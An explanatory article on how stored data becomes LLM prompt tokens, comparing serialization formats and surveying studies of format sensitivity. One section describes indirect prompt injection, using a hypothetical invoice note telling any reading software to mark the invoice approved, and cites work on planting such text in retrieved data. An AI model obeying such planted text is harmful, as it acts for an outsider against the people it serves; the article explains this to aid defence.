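# How data is formatted into language model prompts, and what the formatting does to accuracy and security

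## From stored data to tokens: the steps of a prompt

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens and computes which token is likely to come next. A token is an integer that stands for a piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The sequence a model starts from is its prompt, which has to contain everything the model needs for a given exchange, such as the question, the developer's instructions and the contents of a file. Most of this material starts out in other forms, such as invoices in a database, reports in PDF files or prices on web pages. The formatting layer is the software that extracts the data from these sources, writes it out as text, cuts it, labels it and converts it into tokens. How it does this affects how often the model answers correctly. It also affects security, because the model can treat a sentence that a stranger wrote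 into a web page or an invoice as a command.

Four parties are involved in the process. The data author wrote the values in the source. The tool author wrote the program that fetches them. The application developer wrote the assistant's instructions and connected the tool to the model. The model provider trained the model and set the format of its input. One company may have several of these roles, but the data author is often unknown to the others.

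At an invented company, staff ask an assistant questions about the accounts. One of them wants to know how much the company owes a supplier, Hallam Paper.

### The record and the tool call

The answer is in one row of the company's accounts database:

| Column | Type | Value |
|---|---|---|
| invoice_no | text | 00417 |
| supplier_id | integer | 88 |
| total | decimal, two places | 1840.50 |
| paid | decimal, two places | 600.00 |
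| due | date | 30 October 2026 |
| note | text | Please quote the invoice number. |

The row lacks some of the information needed to answer the question. The supplier's name is in another table, and the row gives only a reference to it, the number 88. No column gives the currency, because the company keeps all its accounts in euros and the bookkeepers know that. A person or a program has to subtract the part payment from the total to get the sum still owing, 1,240.50. The row also has two data authors, because a bookkeeper entered the figures and the supplier typed the note into an invoicing form.

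A language model cannot query the database itself, so the application developer sends it a list of tools along with the question. Each tool is a function with a name, a description and a set of arguments. A tool call is model output, in an agreed format, that names one of these functions and fills in its arguments. Hugging Face maintains the most common library for running open models, and its guide *Tool use* stresses that the model only requests the call. The developer's code has to run the function and add the result to the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps: the application sends a request with the list of tools, receives a tool call, executes the code, sends a second request that includes the tool's output, and receives the final answer or a further call.

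The model can introduce details the user didn't give as early as the function call's arguments. In Hugging Face's example, a user asks for the temperature in Paris, and the model's call specifies "Paris, France" and Celsius, though the user named neither the country nor the unit. Those were good guesses, but if the accounts list both a Hallam Paper Ltd and a Hallam Paper Supplies, a similar guess determines which rows the function looks up.

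### Writing the record as a string

The function finds the row and has to hand back text. Writing structured data as one linear string is called serialization, and the usual notation for it is JSON, which puts named fields between braces:

```
{"invoice_no": "00417", "supplier": "Hallam Paper", "total": 1840.5, "paid": 600.0, "due": "2026-10-30", "note": "Please quote the invoice number."}
```

The tool author controls this step. The function has looked up the supplier's name and dropped the number 88. It has also converted the decimals to floating-point numbers, which removed the total's final zero, and the date to a string. These changes do little harm. But a tool author who expected only questions about the size of invoices might have returned the total and left out the payment. The model would then receive 1840.5 with no sign that 600 had already been paid, and even the most capable model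 would report the wrong debt.

The invoice's missing currency is a subtler case. Hugging Face's sample weather function returns a bare number, so the model receives the string "22" with no unit. The model still answers "22°C", presumably because its own earlier call in the same prompt asked for Celsius. Nothing earlier in the invoice prompt gives the currency, so if the answer includes a currency sign, the model has added it.

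OpenAI leaves the format of a tool's result to the developer. The result should typically be a string, which can contain JSON, an error code or plain prose.

### The message and the chat template

The application developer's code now puts the string into a message, the unit from which these systems build a conversation. A message has content and a role, the label that gives its source. The common roles are system (standing directions for the assistant), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. In the notation of the programming language Python, the invoice message looks like this:

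```
{"role": "tool", "tool_call_id": "call_7", "content": '{"invoice_no": "00417", "supplier": "Hallam Paper", "total": 1840.5, "paid": 600.0, "due": "2026-10-30", "note": "Please quote the invoice number."}'}
```

The id ties the result to the request that led to it. At this point the developer can also shorten the content, delete the note, or add the missing sentence about euros. The developer can choose only from the roles the provider offers. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the company's interface has no tool role, and results go in labelled blocks within user messages.

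The whole string has a single role label, which records the channel that delivered the text but not who wrote it. The bookkeeper's total and the supplier's note are therefore both labeled as tool output, although the total comes from inside the company and the note from outside it.

A list of messages is still not something a model can take in. The chat template, a set of rules that the model provider fixes, joins the messages into one string and marks where each begins, where it ends and whose it is. Many developers never see the result, because the provider's servers do the joining. OpenAI has published the rules for its open-weight gpt-oss models, under the name harmony, so for those models anyone can follow the invoice through. Its message becomes seven parts in a row:

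| Part, in order | Token id | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens a message | 200006 | Model provider |
| Name of the tool, and the assistant as recipient | ordinary text | Developer chooses the name, provider the layout |
| Marker that opens the channel field | 200005 | Model provider |
| Name of the channel, "commentary" | ordinary text | Model provider |
| Marker between header and content | 200008 | Model provider |
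| The serialized invoice | ordinary text | Tool author and data authors |
| Marker that closes the message | 200007 | Model provider |

The documented layout has no field for the id "call_7", so that drops out.

Other messages come before this one. The first is a system message in wording that OpenAI prescribes. It identifies the model as ChatGPT and gives its knowledge cutoff, today's date, the level of reasoning effort and the valid output channels. The second is a developer message with the assistant's instructions and the list of tools, which the formatting software has converted from JSON into something close to TypeScript type declarations. The user's question, the model's reasoning about it, the tool call and the invoice follow. Nobody at the company wrote a good part of this text. The template also removes text. Once the model has given its final answer, OpenAI instructs developers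 in its guide to drop the reasoning behind it before they send the next question. Only reasoning that led to a tool call has to be sent back, along with the tool's result.

The string ends with the opening of an assistant message that has no content yet. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model continues the sequence it is given, so without this opening it may keep writing the user's message.

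Providers use different templates, so the same invoice from the same tool reaches different models as different text. Hugging Face shows two models built on the same base model. One puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message, and the other puts a role marker before every turn. Hugging Face warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4* describes another variant, in which tool calls have their own syntax and a special marker replaces the quotation marks around strings.

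### The token ids

In the last step, the tokenizer converts the text into token ids. Together AI's *Tokens and tokenization* describes how the program splits the text into chunks and then looks up each chunk in a fixed table. A space is usually in the same chunk as the word after it. Most tokenizers get their table from byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur side by side until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers want. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, as *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) notes.

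OpenAI's harmony guide contains a short real example. The sentence "2 + 2 = 4." becomes

```
17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13
```

in which 17 is the character 2, both times, and 13 is the full stop. The invoice message comes out in the same manner, only longer:

```
200006, 9001, 9002, 9003, 9004, 200005, 9005, 200008, 9006, 9007, 9008, ..., 9061, 200007
```

The four ids above 200,000 are OpenAI's, and the ones starting at 9001 are placeholders for ordinary text. The markers have their own ids because they are reserved tokens that the template can insert but ordinary text should never produce. The model maps every id to a learned vector (a list of numbers) and uses these vectors in all later computation.

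Byte-pair encoding is lossless, according to the notes for *tiktoken*, OpenAI's tokenizer library, so the ids convert back into exactly the text that was encoded. But decoding can't recover information that was already absent from that text, such as the payment that a tool author left out or the missing word "euros".

### One channel for instructions and data

The developer's instructions, the user's question, the bookkeeper's total and the supplier's note now form a single sequence of integers. Role markers divide the sequence, and providers intend each role to carry a certain authority. The harmony format ranks the roles, from highest authority to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The invoice arrives as tool output, so if it conflicts with any other message, the model should follow the other message. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell,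 2026) states that tool output "should be incorporated, but never obeyed".

AT&T's telephone network of the 1960s had the same layout. It carried switching commands as tones on the same line as the voices, so a caller who played a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone could call for free. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier, recounts how AT&T altered the tones and tried to keep them secret, which did not fix the general weakness. A new system fixed it in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases have a comparable remedy for SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and a carelessly written program pastes it into a query. A parameterised query passes the typed value separately, so the database engine cannot run it as a command.

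Nobody has found such a remedy for language models. For this reason, David C calls the comparison with SQL dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He argues that inside the model there are no data and no instructions, only a next token to predict, so a complete fix may never come. That slightly overstates the case for the input, which does contain role labels. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a simple rule would recover the source of any passage: go back to the last genuine marker and read the role after it. But nothing outside the model enforces that rule in the way a database engine prevents parameters from being executed. The model respects role labels only as far as it has been trained to.

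Stripping data of all influence on the output would not help either, since influence is the reason for putting data in the prompt. Schneier on Security calls this influence a feature of language models and also what makes the attacks possible. If the supplier's note said that invoice 00417 replaces an earlier one, the assistant's answer should change. The actual note, a request to quote the invoice number, is grammatically an instruction, and the assistant should pass it on to whoever makes the payment. A note telling any software that reads it to mark the invoice as approved is also an instruction, but the assistant should not act on it. To tell these notes apart, a reader has to work out who is addressing whom, and with what authority.

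When the model acts on such a note, the company has suffered a prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The term dates from 2022, and early work on the attack assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to the system plants text in data that the system is likely to retrieve. They demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant of the time, among other targets, and likened processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

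The invoice, like every other source of data, therefore raises two questions: is the text faithful to the data, and can the data act as an instruction? Solving one problem can make the other worse. If a tool author drops the note field, the supplier can no longer use it to put instructions in the prompt. But if the fact that invoice 00417 replaces an earlier one was recorded only in the note, the company may pay twice.

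## Database records and tables written as text

The accounts tool returned JSON, but its author could have chosen any of several notations. They differ in which facts about a record survive and in how many tokens they take. Another record from the same invented company, this time from its table of supplier accounts, brings out most of the differences, because each of its four values is awkward in some way:

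| Column | Type | Value | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| account | text | 00317 | Looks like a number |
| balance | decimal | null | Nobody has worked it out yet |
| opened | text | 03/04/2026 | 3 April or 4 March |
| note | text | Paper, card | Contains a comma |

A database uses null to mark a value that is unknown or does not apply. Null differs from zero and empty text, which are both values. In a record of what a company owes a supplier, zero means that it owes nothing. Empty text could be a note that somebody left blank. A missing field means that the record has no place for the value.

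### The common notations

In JSON the record looks like this:

```
{"account": "00317", "balance": null, "opened": "03/04/2026", "note": "Paper, card"}
```

JSON has text strings, numbers, true and false, null, lists and records with named fields, and lists and records can be nested to any depth. The quotation marks show that 00317 is text. JSON does not allow leading zeros in numbers, so a program that treats the account as a number has to write 317, which may not match any account. JSON has no date type. The string 03/04/2026 is as ambiguous in JSON, and in every other notation here, as it was in the database. Only the tool author can fix this, by finding out which day the clerk meant and writing it in a form such as 2026-04-03.

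CSV (comma-separated values) has a line of column names and then one line per record:

```
account,balance,opened,note
00317,,03/04/2026,"Paper, card"
```

CSV has no types and cannot nest one record inside another. Nandakishore (2026), in *JTON*, adds that it cannot distinguish a blank cell from null. A CSV file keeps the leading zeros of 00317, but they usually disappear when a spreadsheet or data library opens the file, guesses that the column is numeric and saves the value as 317. CSV can also keep the final zero of 1840.50, which the accounts tool lost when converting the record to JSON, if the program writes the database's decimal unchanged.

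A missing type label is a bigger problem for a program than for a model, which receives the same characters for account number 00317 with or without quotation marks. The type matters when the model copies the account number into a tool call, because if the model sends it as the number 317, the search may find nothing.

A Markdown table separates cells with upright bars, known as pipes, and puts a line of hyphens under the header:

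```
| account | balance | opened | note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00317 |  | 03/04/2026 | Paper, card |
```

The comma is harmless here, but the blank balance is as unclear as in CSV. An HTML table, the notation of web pages, puts every cell between tags:

```
<tr><td>00317</td><td></td><td>03/04/2026</td><td>Paper, card</td></tr>
```

HTML has no types for cell values either, but it can represent merged cells and tables inside tables. XML has similar tags, but the writer of the document chooses their names, so the account becomes `<account>00317</account>`. XML can nest to any depth. All its values are text, and their types are defined in a separate schema that a prompt seldom includes.

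YAML, a notation common in configuration files, shows nesting by indentation and makes most quotation marks optional:

```
account: "00317"
balance: null
opened: 03/04/2026
note: Paper, card
```

Masciari, Orlando and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?*, warn that this flexibility can lead to inconsistent readings. For example, if the account number 00317 is written without quotation marks, software that follows YAML 1.2 reads it as 317, while software that follows YAML 1.1 reads it as a base-8 number and returns 207.

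A developer can also write the record as sentences: "Hallam Paper's account, 00317, dates from 3 April 2026. Nobody has calculated its balance." In prose, the developer can explain why the balance is null and name the month, which a table cell does not do by itself. But a program cannot reliably turn the sentences back into a record, and somebody has to write a template that covers every case. A careless template produces "The balance is None", because Python prints a null as None.

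### Delimiters inside values

A delimiter is a character, or several, that marks where a piece of data begins or ends. Suppose a program builds the CSV line by simply putting commas between the four values:

```
00317,,03/04/2026,Paper, card
```

The line now has five values under four column names. Since the note comes last, a reader can guess what happened. If the note were in the second column, every later value, including the opening date, would shift one column to the right. Programmers call this problem a delimiter collision.

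The remedy is escaping, which rewrites characters in the data so that they aren't read as delimiters. CSV puts quotation marks around the whole value and doubles any quotation mark inside it. JSON puts a backslash before a quotation mark and writes a line break as `\n`. HTML and XML replace the opening angle bracket with `&lt;`. Markdown tables use a backslash before a pipe, but a line break in the note would still end the row, so the program has to replace it.

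A program can also escape too often. If it converts the record to JSON and then converts that string to JSON again, the second conversion puts a backslash before each of the 14 quotation marks. The model receives a more cluttered string that uses more tokens for the same four values.

Correct escaping guarantees that a parser (a program that reads the notation by its rules) recovers the original values. It doesn't guarantee how a language model will handle an instruction inside a value, because a model is not a parser.

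### Repeated field names and the compact notations

With n records of k fields each, a JSON list contains n × k field names, and a CSV file contains k. Three accounts with two fields show the effect:

```
[{"account":"00317","balance":null},{"account":"00318","balance":0},{"account":"00319","balance":250}]
```

This takes 102 characters. Each name has seven letters and brings two quotation marks and a colon with it, so the six names account for 60 of the 102. The CSV version takes 40 characters, line breaks included:

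```
account,balance
00317,
00318,0
00319,250
```

At 1,000 records, the field names and their punctuation would take up 20,000 characters of JSON, while the CSV header would stay the same length. However, CSV is shorter partly because it loses information when it drops the word null and the quotation marks that identify account numbers as text. Several designers have tried to write the field names only once while keeping JSON's data types.

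The best documented of these notations is Token-Oriented Object Notation, or TOON, which Schopplich (2026), in *TOON Specification*, defines in full:

```
[3]{account,balance}:
  "00317",null
  "00318",0
  "00319",250
```

The header gives the number of rows and the column names. TOON requires quotation marks only where a decoder (a program that turns the text back into data) could misread a value. Strings that need them include those that are empty, look like numbers or the word null, or contain a colon, a bracket or the table's delimiter. "Paper, card" therefore needs quotation marks in a comma-separated table but not in a tab-separated one. If an account number with leading zeros is left unquoted, a decoder must still treat it as text. The rules remove trailing zeros from decimals, so the number 1840.50 becomes 1840.5.

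TOON's table form works only if all the records have the same fields and none contains a list or another record. Otherwise TOON uses an indented list that repeats the field names for each record, much like YAML.

JTON extends JSON, so every valid JSON document is also valid JTON. Its table form, Zen Grid, fits on one line:

```
[3: account, balance; "00317", null; "00318", 0; "00319", 250]
```

The software chooses this form for a list of two or more records if at least 70% of them have the same fields as the first. This rule is looser than TOON's, so a record without a balance field has to appear in the grid with a missing or blank cell. The decoder turns that into null, which gives the record a balance field it didn't originally have.

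Deekeswar (2026), in *ONTO*, turns the table on its side and gives each field one line:

```
Accounts[3]:
    account: `00317`|`00318`|`00319`
    balance: |0|250
```

In ONTO, backticks force a value to be text, and if nothing comes before the first pipe, the first balance is null. Fields can be nested by indentation, but all the records in a block must have the same fields. Each record's values are on separate lines, so to get the balance of the 600th account, a reader has to find the 600th value on the balance line. An unescaped pipe in one note would give every later account the wrong note.

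TOON and JTON each take 62 characters for the three accounts and ONTO takes 69, all more than CSV but fewer than JSON. TOON and JTON each add 22 characters to the CSV version. Ten of these, six quotation marks and the word null, preserve the data types. The other 12 are the row count, brackets, a colon and spaces.

The notations treat an absent value in these ways:

| Notation | Null | Empty text | Missing field | Zero |
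|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | `null` | `""` | Name absent | `0` |
| YAML | `null`, or nothing after the colon | `""` | Name absent | `0` |
| XML | Empty element, or a special attribute | Empty element | Element absent | `0` |
| CSV | Blank | Blank | Blank | `0` |
| Markdown or HTML table | Blank | Blank | Blank | `0` |
| TOON | `null` | `""` | Name absent, so no table form | `0` |
| JTON's Zen Grid | `null` | `""` | Becomes null | `0` |
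| ONTO | Nothing between pipes | Two backticks | Needs a separate block | `0` |

Some databases export null to CSV as a blank and empty text as a pair of quotation marks, but this helps only a reader who knows the convention. Zero stays distinct from both in every format, unless a program has already replaced every null with 0 to make a column easier to add up. If the amount owed to Hallam Paper was null, the model would then report that the company owes it nothing, when the amount is unknown.

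TOON's row count lets a decoder detect lost rows. A prompt usually isn't run through a decoder, so the model would have to detect them. The TOON project tested this by deleting three rows from a table of 20, leaving the declared count unchanged, and asking four models whether the data was complete. The models were small or fast, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, and none detected the missing rows. The test asked each model only one question, but the result suggests that a program should check the count before the text goes into the prompt.

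When Masciari and colleagues asked models to write TOON rather than read it, the output was shorter than with JSON, XML or YAML but had more structural errors, especially from smaller models. Zen Grid did better in Nandakishore's test, where all 144 attempts by 12 models parsed, but the largest table had only eight rows.

### Measured token savings

The saving in tokens depends on the shape of the data and on which JSON serves as the baseline. Indented JSON has line breaks and spaces for human readers, and compact JSON leaves them out. The TOON project counted tokens for both with o200k_base, the tokenizer it gives for GPT-5. The percentages below compare each notation with compact JSON:

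| Notation | Flat employee records | Nested and irregular data |
|---|---|---|
| CSV | 47,102 (−40%) | Cannot express it |
| TOON | 49,919 (−37%) | 227,830 (+15%) |
| Compact JSON | 79,059 | 198,546 |
| YAML | 100,011 (+27%) | 241,474 (+22%) |
| Indented JSON | 127,063 (+61%) | 291,711 (+47%) |
| XML | 146,579 (+85%) | 330,206 (+66%) |

Removing the indentation from JSON saves 38% on the flat records. TOON saves much more on those records, though CSV is shorter still. On the nested and irregular data, TOON is longer than compact JSON because few of the lists qualify for the table form. The project advertises a saving of about 40%, relative to indented JSON. In the same test, TOON averaged 2,759 tokens and compact JSON averaged 3,104, so TOON saved 11% relative to compact JSON. The project suggests considering CSV for flat tables and compact JSON for deeply nested data.

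Nandakishore gives a formula for the saving of Zen Grid over compact JSON:

saving = (n − 1) × k × (h + 3)

In this formula, n is the number of rows, k is the number of columns, h is the average number of tokens in a column name, and the 3 stands for the punctuation around each field in JSON. For 100 employee records with four columns, the formula predicts a saving of at least 1,584 tokens (99 × 4 × 4), since each column name takes at least one token. The measured saving was 393 tokens out of 1,742, or about one token per field instead of four. This is probably because tokenizers merge neighbouring punctuation marks, so JSON's punctuation takes fewer tokens than its character count suggests. Zen Grid also has its own separators and quotation marks, which offset some of the saving. The saving still grows in proportion to the number of rows, as the formula predicts.

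Zen Grid saves more tokens when column names are long. Over seven further data sets of 20 to 25 rows, it saved 28.5% on average against compact JSON, and 60% on Twitter data with names such as favorite_count. Nandakishore calls all seven sets real-world data, but four were generated. For the GitHub data, which was not generated, Nandakishore reports a 15% saving, but a separate comparison in the same paper lists 968 tokens for both notations. CSV used the fewest tokens on all three data sets in that comparison.

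ONTO reportedly uses 46–51% fewer tokens than JSON, measured on 1,000 generated records with GPT-4's tokenizer. The JSON in that test still had its optional spaces, and Deekeswar acknowledges the lack of a minified baseline, so the saving over compact JSON is probably smaller. The paper's token breakdown is also doubtful, though the total counts don't depend on it. The paper attributes 42,000 tokens to JSON's field names in one place and about 24,000 in another. It also attributes 5,000 tokens to ONTO's indentation, though ONTO indents once per field, not once per record.

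Fewer tokens should also mean faster answers, and Deekeswar measured an improvement of about 10% in total time with a small model on a home graphics card. But the model began to answer within about five seconds even when the JSON prompt had nearly 80,000 tokens, which is fast enough to suggest that the software had cut the prompt short.

### Merged cells and headers in several rows

Tables in reports often have a layout that database tables lack. Suppose the company prints a summary in which the heading 2025 stretches over two columns, Invoiced and Paid, and 2026 over another two. In CSV it becomes

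```
Supplier,2025,,2026,
,Invoiced,Paid,Invoiced,Paid
Hallam Paper,900.00,900.00,1840.50,600.00
```

On the printed page, a reader can see that the last figure is what the company paid in 2026. In the string, the reader has to count to the fifth value, find the fifth name in the second line, find a blank in the first line, and then decide that the blank continues the heading to its left. Nothing marks the blank as a continuation, so it could equally be a column without a name.

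Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, rank tables by the structure that a notation has to express. The levels are cumulative, so a notation that fails at one level fails at all the higher ones:

| Level | What it adds | Notations that can express it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grid of cells | All of those compared |
| 2 | A header | All, though CSV only in part |
| 3 | Merged cells | HTML, LaTeX, LTEM; MultiMarkdown in part |
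| 4 | Headers grouped under other headers | HTML, LaTeX, LTEM; MultiMarkdown in part |
| 5 | Stacked sections with the same columns | LaTeX, LTEM; HTML in part |
| 6 | Several tables with different columns | LaTeX, LTEM; HTML in part |

LaTeX is the typesetting language of many scientific papers, and MultiMarkdown is an older extension of Markdown. LTEM is Kim and colleagues' own extension, and in it the summary keeps its headings:

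```
| Supplier | 2025 | << | 2026 | << |
| ^^ | Invoiced | Paid | Invoiced | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallam Paper | 900.00 | 900.00 | 1840.50 | 600.00 |
```

In LTEM, a double angle bracket merges a cell with the one on its left, and a double caret merges it with the one above. Every row above the line of hyphens is a header. In a benchmark of 1,089 generated tables, the average table took 149 tokens in CSV, 217 in Markdown, 228 in LTEM and 392 in HTML. The LTEM figure excludes the short syntax guide that the prompt must also contain.

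LTEM's new markers can also conflict with the text in a table's cells. Its published grammar reserves the dollar sign for formulas and the at sign for references to other tables, and it has no escape for either. A cell containing an e-mail address or a price in dollars would therefore break the rules, although one of Kim and colleagues' examples lists an annual fee of $95.

Developers can often avoid special syntax by rewriting the table before they serialize it. The columns of the summary could become "2025 invoiced", "2025 paid" and so on, which even CSV can hold. For merged data cells, developers usually repeat the value in every row that the cell covers. This is safe for a region or a category but not for an amount. If three projects share a budget of 500, the table will list 500 three times, and a model that adds up the column will get 1,500. Losing merged cells does not always lead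 to wrong answers, however, since the models that Kim and colleagues tested did almost as well with plain Markdown as with LTEM at every level.

### Long numbers and identifiers

Whatever the notation, the values still have to go through the tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding keeps common strings whole, and Karim, Ragab Hassen and Batatia (2025), in *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training*, explain that it builds rare ones from smaller pieces it already has. Most account numbers are rare strings. Many tokenizers also have a special rule for digits. OpenAI's o200k_base cuts a run of digits, from the left, into groups of at most three:

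| Text | Groups of digits |
|---|---|
| 317 | 317 |
| 00317 | 003, 17 |
| 124050 | 124, 050 |
| 1240500 | 124, 050, 0 |
| 1,240,500 | 1, 240, 500 |

The account number 00317 therefore shares no group with the number 317. The third and fourth rows begin with the same two groups, even though one number is ten times the other. Separating thousands with commas makes the groups match the way people read the number, but it adds tokens, and in CSV the program must then escape the value.

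It is uncertain how much this splitting harms current models, but it clearly does not stop them from copying numbers. In the TOON project's benchmark, four models looked up single values, such as a salary of 75000, with at least 98.5% accuracy in every notation, even though the rule splits that salary in two. On totals, averages and simple counts, accuracy fell to between 51% and 62%. Those questions also require the model to find the right rows and do arithmetic, and the benchmark did not compare ways of splitting digits, so the lower scores may have little to do with the tokenizer.

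Karim and colleagues propose a tokenizer for tables that uses fixed tokens for the structure and for columns with few distinct values, and byte-pair encoding only for the remaining values. They used it to turn 31 million records of network traffic into just over a billion tokens, and evaluated its speed and compression, which do not show whether a model reads the numbers any better. The tokenizer helps only someone who is training a new model. A tool author who works with an existing model can do the arithmetic in code and put the result in the record, such as a field with the 1,240.50 still owing on Hallam Paper's invoice.

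## How much the format changes a model's answers

Format sensitivity is the change in a model's accuracy when the same content comes in a different format. Suppose the company's assistant gets 80 of 100 test questions right when the supplier records are in JSON and 86 when they are in CSV. The difference may be due to the format or to luck. Published estimates of format sensitivity range from almost zero to more than 70 percentage points, and depend heavily on what the researchers varied, how many questions they asked and how they marked the answers.

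### Early findings

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) report the largest figure in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied details that don't affect meaning, such as spacing, separators and capital letters. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes their method, FormatSpread, which reports the difference between a model's best and worst scores. That difference reached 76 points on some tasks.

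*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compared plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), no format was best throughout the comparison, and GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still affected by it.

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put a few worked examples before each question and varied only the character between the examples, choosing from 30 that were neither letters nor digits. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. They could put any of the models first in the ranking by choosing the right character. On a test of common sense, the gap was larger for the 70-billion-parameter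 Llama (40 points) than for the 8-billion-parameter one (29.1 points).

GPT-4o scored 78.59% on MMLU with an at sign between the examples, the best of the 30 characters tested, and 32.97% with a question mark, the worst. The average across all 30 was 69.30%, with a standard deviation of 8.80 points. The at sign's score was about one standard deviation above the average and the question mark's was about four below, so most of the gap between them comes from the question mark's unusually low score.

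Su and colleagues also partly remedied the problem by stating in the prompt which character separated the examples, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points. These three studies give reason to be cautious about benchmark scores, but they don't show whether the accounts tool should use commas or pipes. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and Su and colleagues varied the character between examples, not between the fields of a record.

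### How to read a reported spread

The gap between a model's best and worst scores across formats is often called the spread. It can't be negative, and it grows as a researcher tries more formats, even when the choice of format has no real effect on accuracy.

Suppose a developer writes the supplier records in ten formats and tests each with 100 separate questions. The model's true accuracy is 80% in all ten. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

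standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points, where p is the true accuracy and n the number of questions. Some formats will score above 80% by luck and others below. With ten independent scores that follow a normal distribution, the highest exceeds the lowest by 3.08 standard errors on average, or about 12 points. The multiplier depends only on the number of formats:

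| Formats tried | Expected gap, in standard errors | Expected gap at 80% with 100 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 4.5 points |
| 4 | 2.06 | 8.2 points |
| 10 | 3.08 | 12.3 points |
| 30 | 4.09 | 16.3 points |

The best-scoring of the ten formats will score about 86% on average. If the developer adopts it because of that score, accuracy on new questions will return to 80%. Retesting the format on questions not used to choose it would reveal the drop.

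Most researchers use the same questions for every format, which reduces the noise. Only questions that the model gets right in one format and wrong in another can then produce a gap. If d is the share of such questions for two equally good formats, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(d / n). In the example, switching from separate to shared questions with d = 10% lowers the standard error of the difference from 5.7 points to 3.2, and the expected gap among the ten formats from about 12 points to about 7.

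Using the same questions throughout makes the comparison more precise, but it does not make the 80% itself more certain, because all ten scores depend on the same sample of questions. Asking each question three times averages out the model's own randomness but does not enlarge the sample, which still covers only 100 facts.

Chance cannot explain the results of Su and colleagues. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so for a model with 70% accuracy, chance alone would produce a gap of less than two points, on average, between the best and worst of 30 characters. Much of the later evidence comes from far smaller tests, where chance can produce larger gaps.

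### Agents that read files and call tools

*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) tested 11 models on writing database queries. McMillan gave the models a description of the database's tables and columns in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON. In the main condition, each model worked as an agent that searched the description files with grep, a standard text-search program, and read the parts it selected. McMillan then ran the model's query and compared the returned rows with the correct ones. An answer passed if the rows common to both sets made up at least 90% of all the rows in either.

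Averaged over the models, accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown and 72.3% with both JSON and TOON. Differences of this size would arise nearly half the time if format had no effect (p = 0.484). An average can hide opposite effects in different models, however, so the results for each model matter too. The last column below is the gap that chance alone would produce on average with 100 separate questions per format, which is roughly the number of runs behind each score:

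| Model | YAML | Markdown | JSON | TOON | Gap | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 86% | 88% | 90% | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 84% | 88% | 83% | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 83% | 85% | 83% | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78% | 78% | 76% | 76% | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 79% | 75% | 74% | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 72% | 73% | 75% | 12.2 | 8.8 |
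| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 80% | 79% | 70% | 10.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 82% | 71% | 77% | 71% | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60% | 72% | 59% | 61% | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 71% | 51% | 63% | 20.1 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 49% | 45% | 48% | 9.8 | 10.3 |

McMillan contrasts gaps of 9.8 to 20.1 points in open models with gaps of 1.6 to 5.4 in frontier models. The frontier range leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from a frontier laboratory, which had a gap of 12.2. Part of the contrast is also statistical, since scores near 50% vary more from sample to sample than scores near 90%. But the open models do seem more sensitive to format. The average gap expected from chance is 9.6 points for the five open models and 7.9 for the other six, including Haiku, while the average measured gaps are 12.9 and 5.2. The clearest case is Llama 4 Maverick, with a gap of 20.1 points. With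 separate questions for each format, chance would give a single model a gap that large about one time in fifty.

The choice of model mattered more than the format. The three strongest models averaged 86.0% and the five open ones 64.6%.

In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) tested tool-calling agents on four benchmarks, using five open-weight configurations. They rewrote the tool descriptions and results in TOON or in TRON, which defines a repeated structure once and then lists only the values. Average accuracy fell by up to 9 points with TOON, while the change with TRON ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 14.

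Accuracy changed much more in some individual tests than it did on average. On one group of function-calling tasks, Mistral-Small-24B scored 89% with JSON and 53% with TOON. On another benchmark, the same model gained 13 points with TOON and 17 with TRON. Kutschka and Geiger hypothesize that the shorter notation removed clutter from long tool descriptions.

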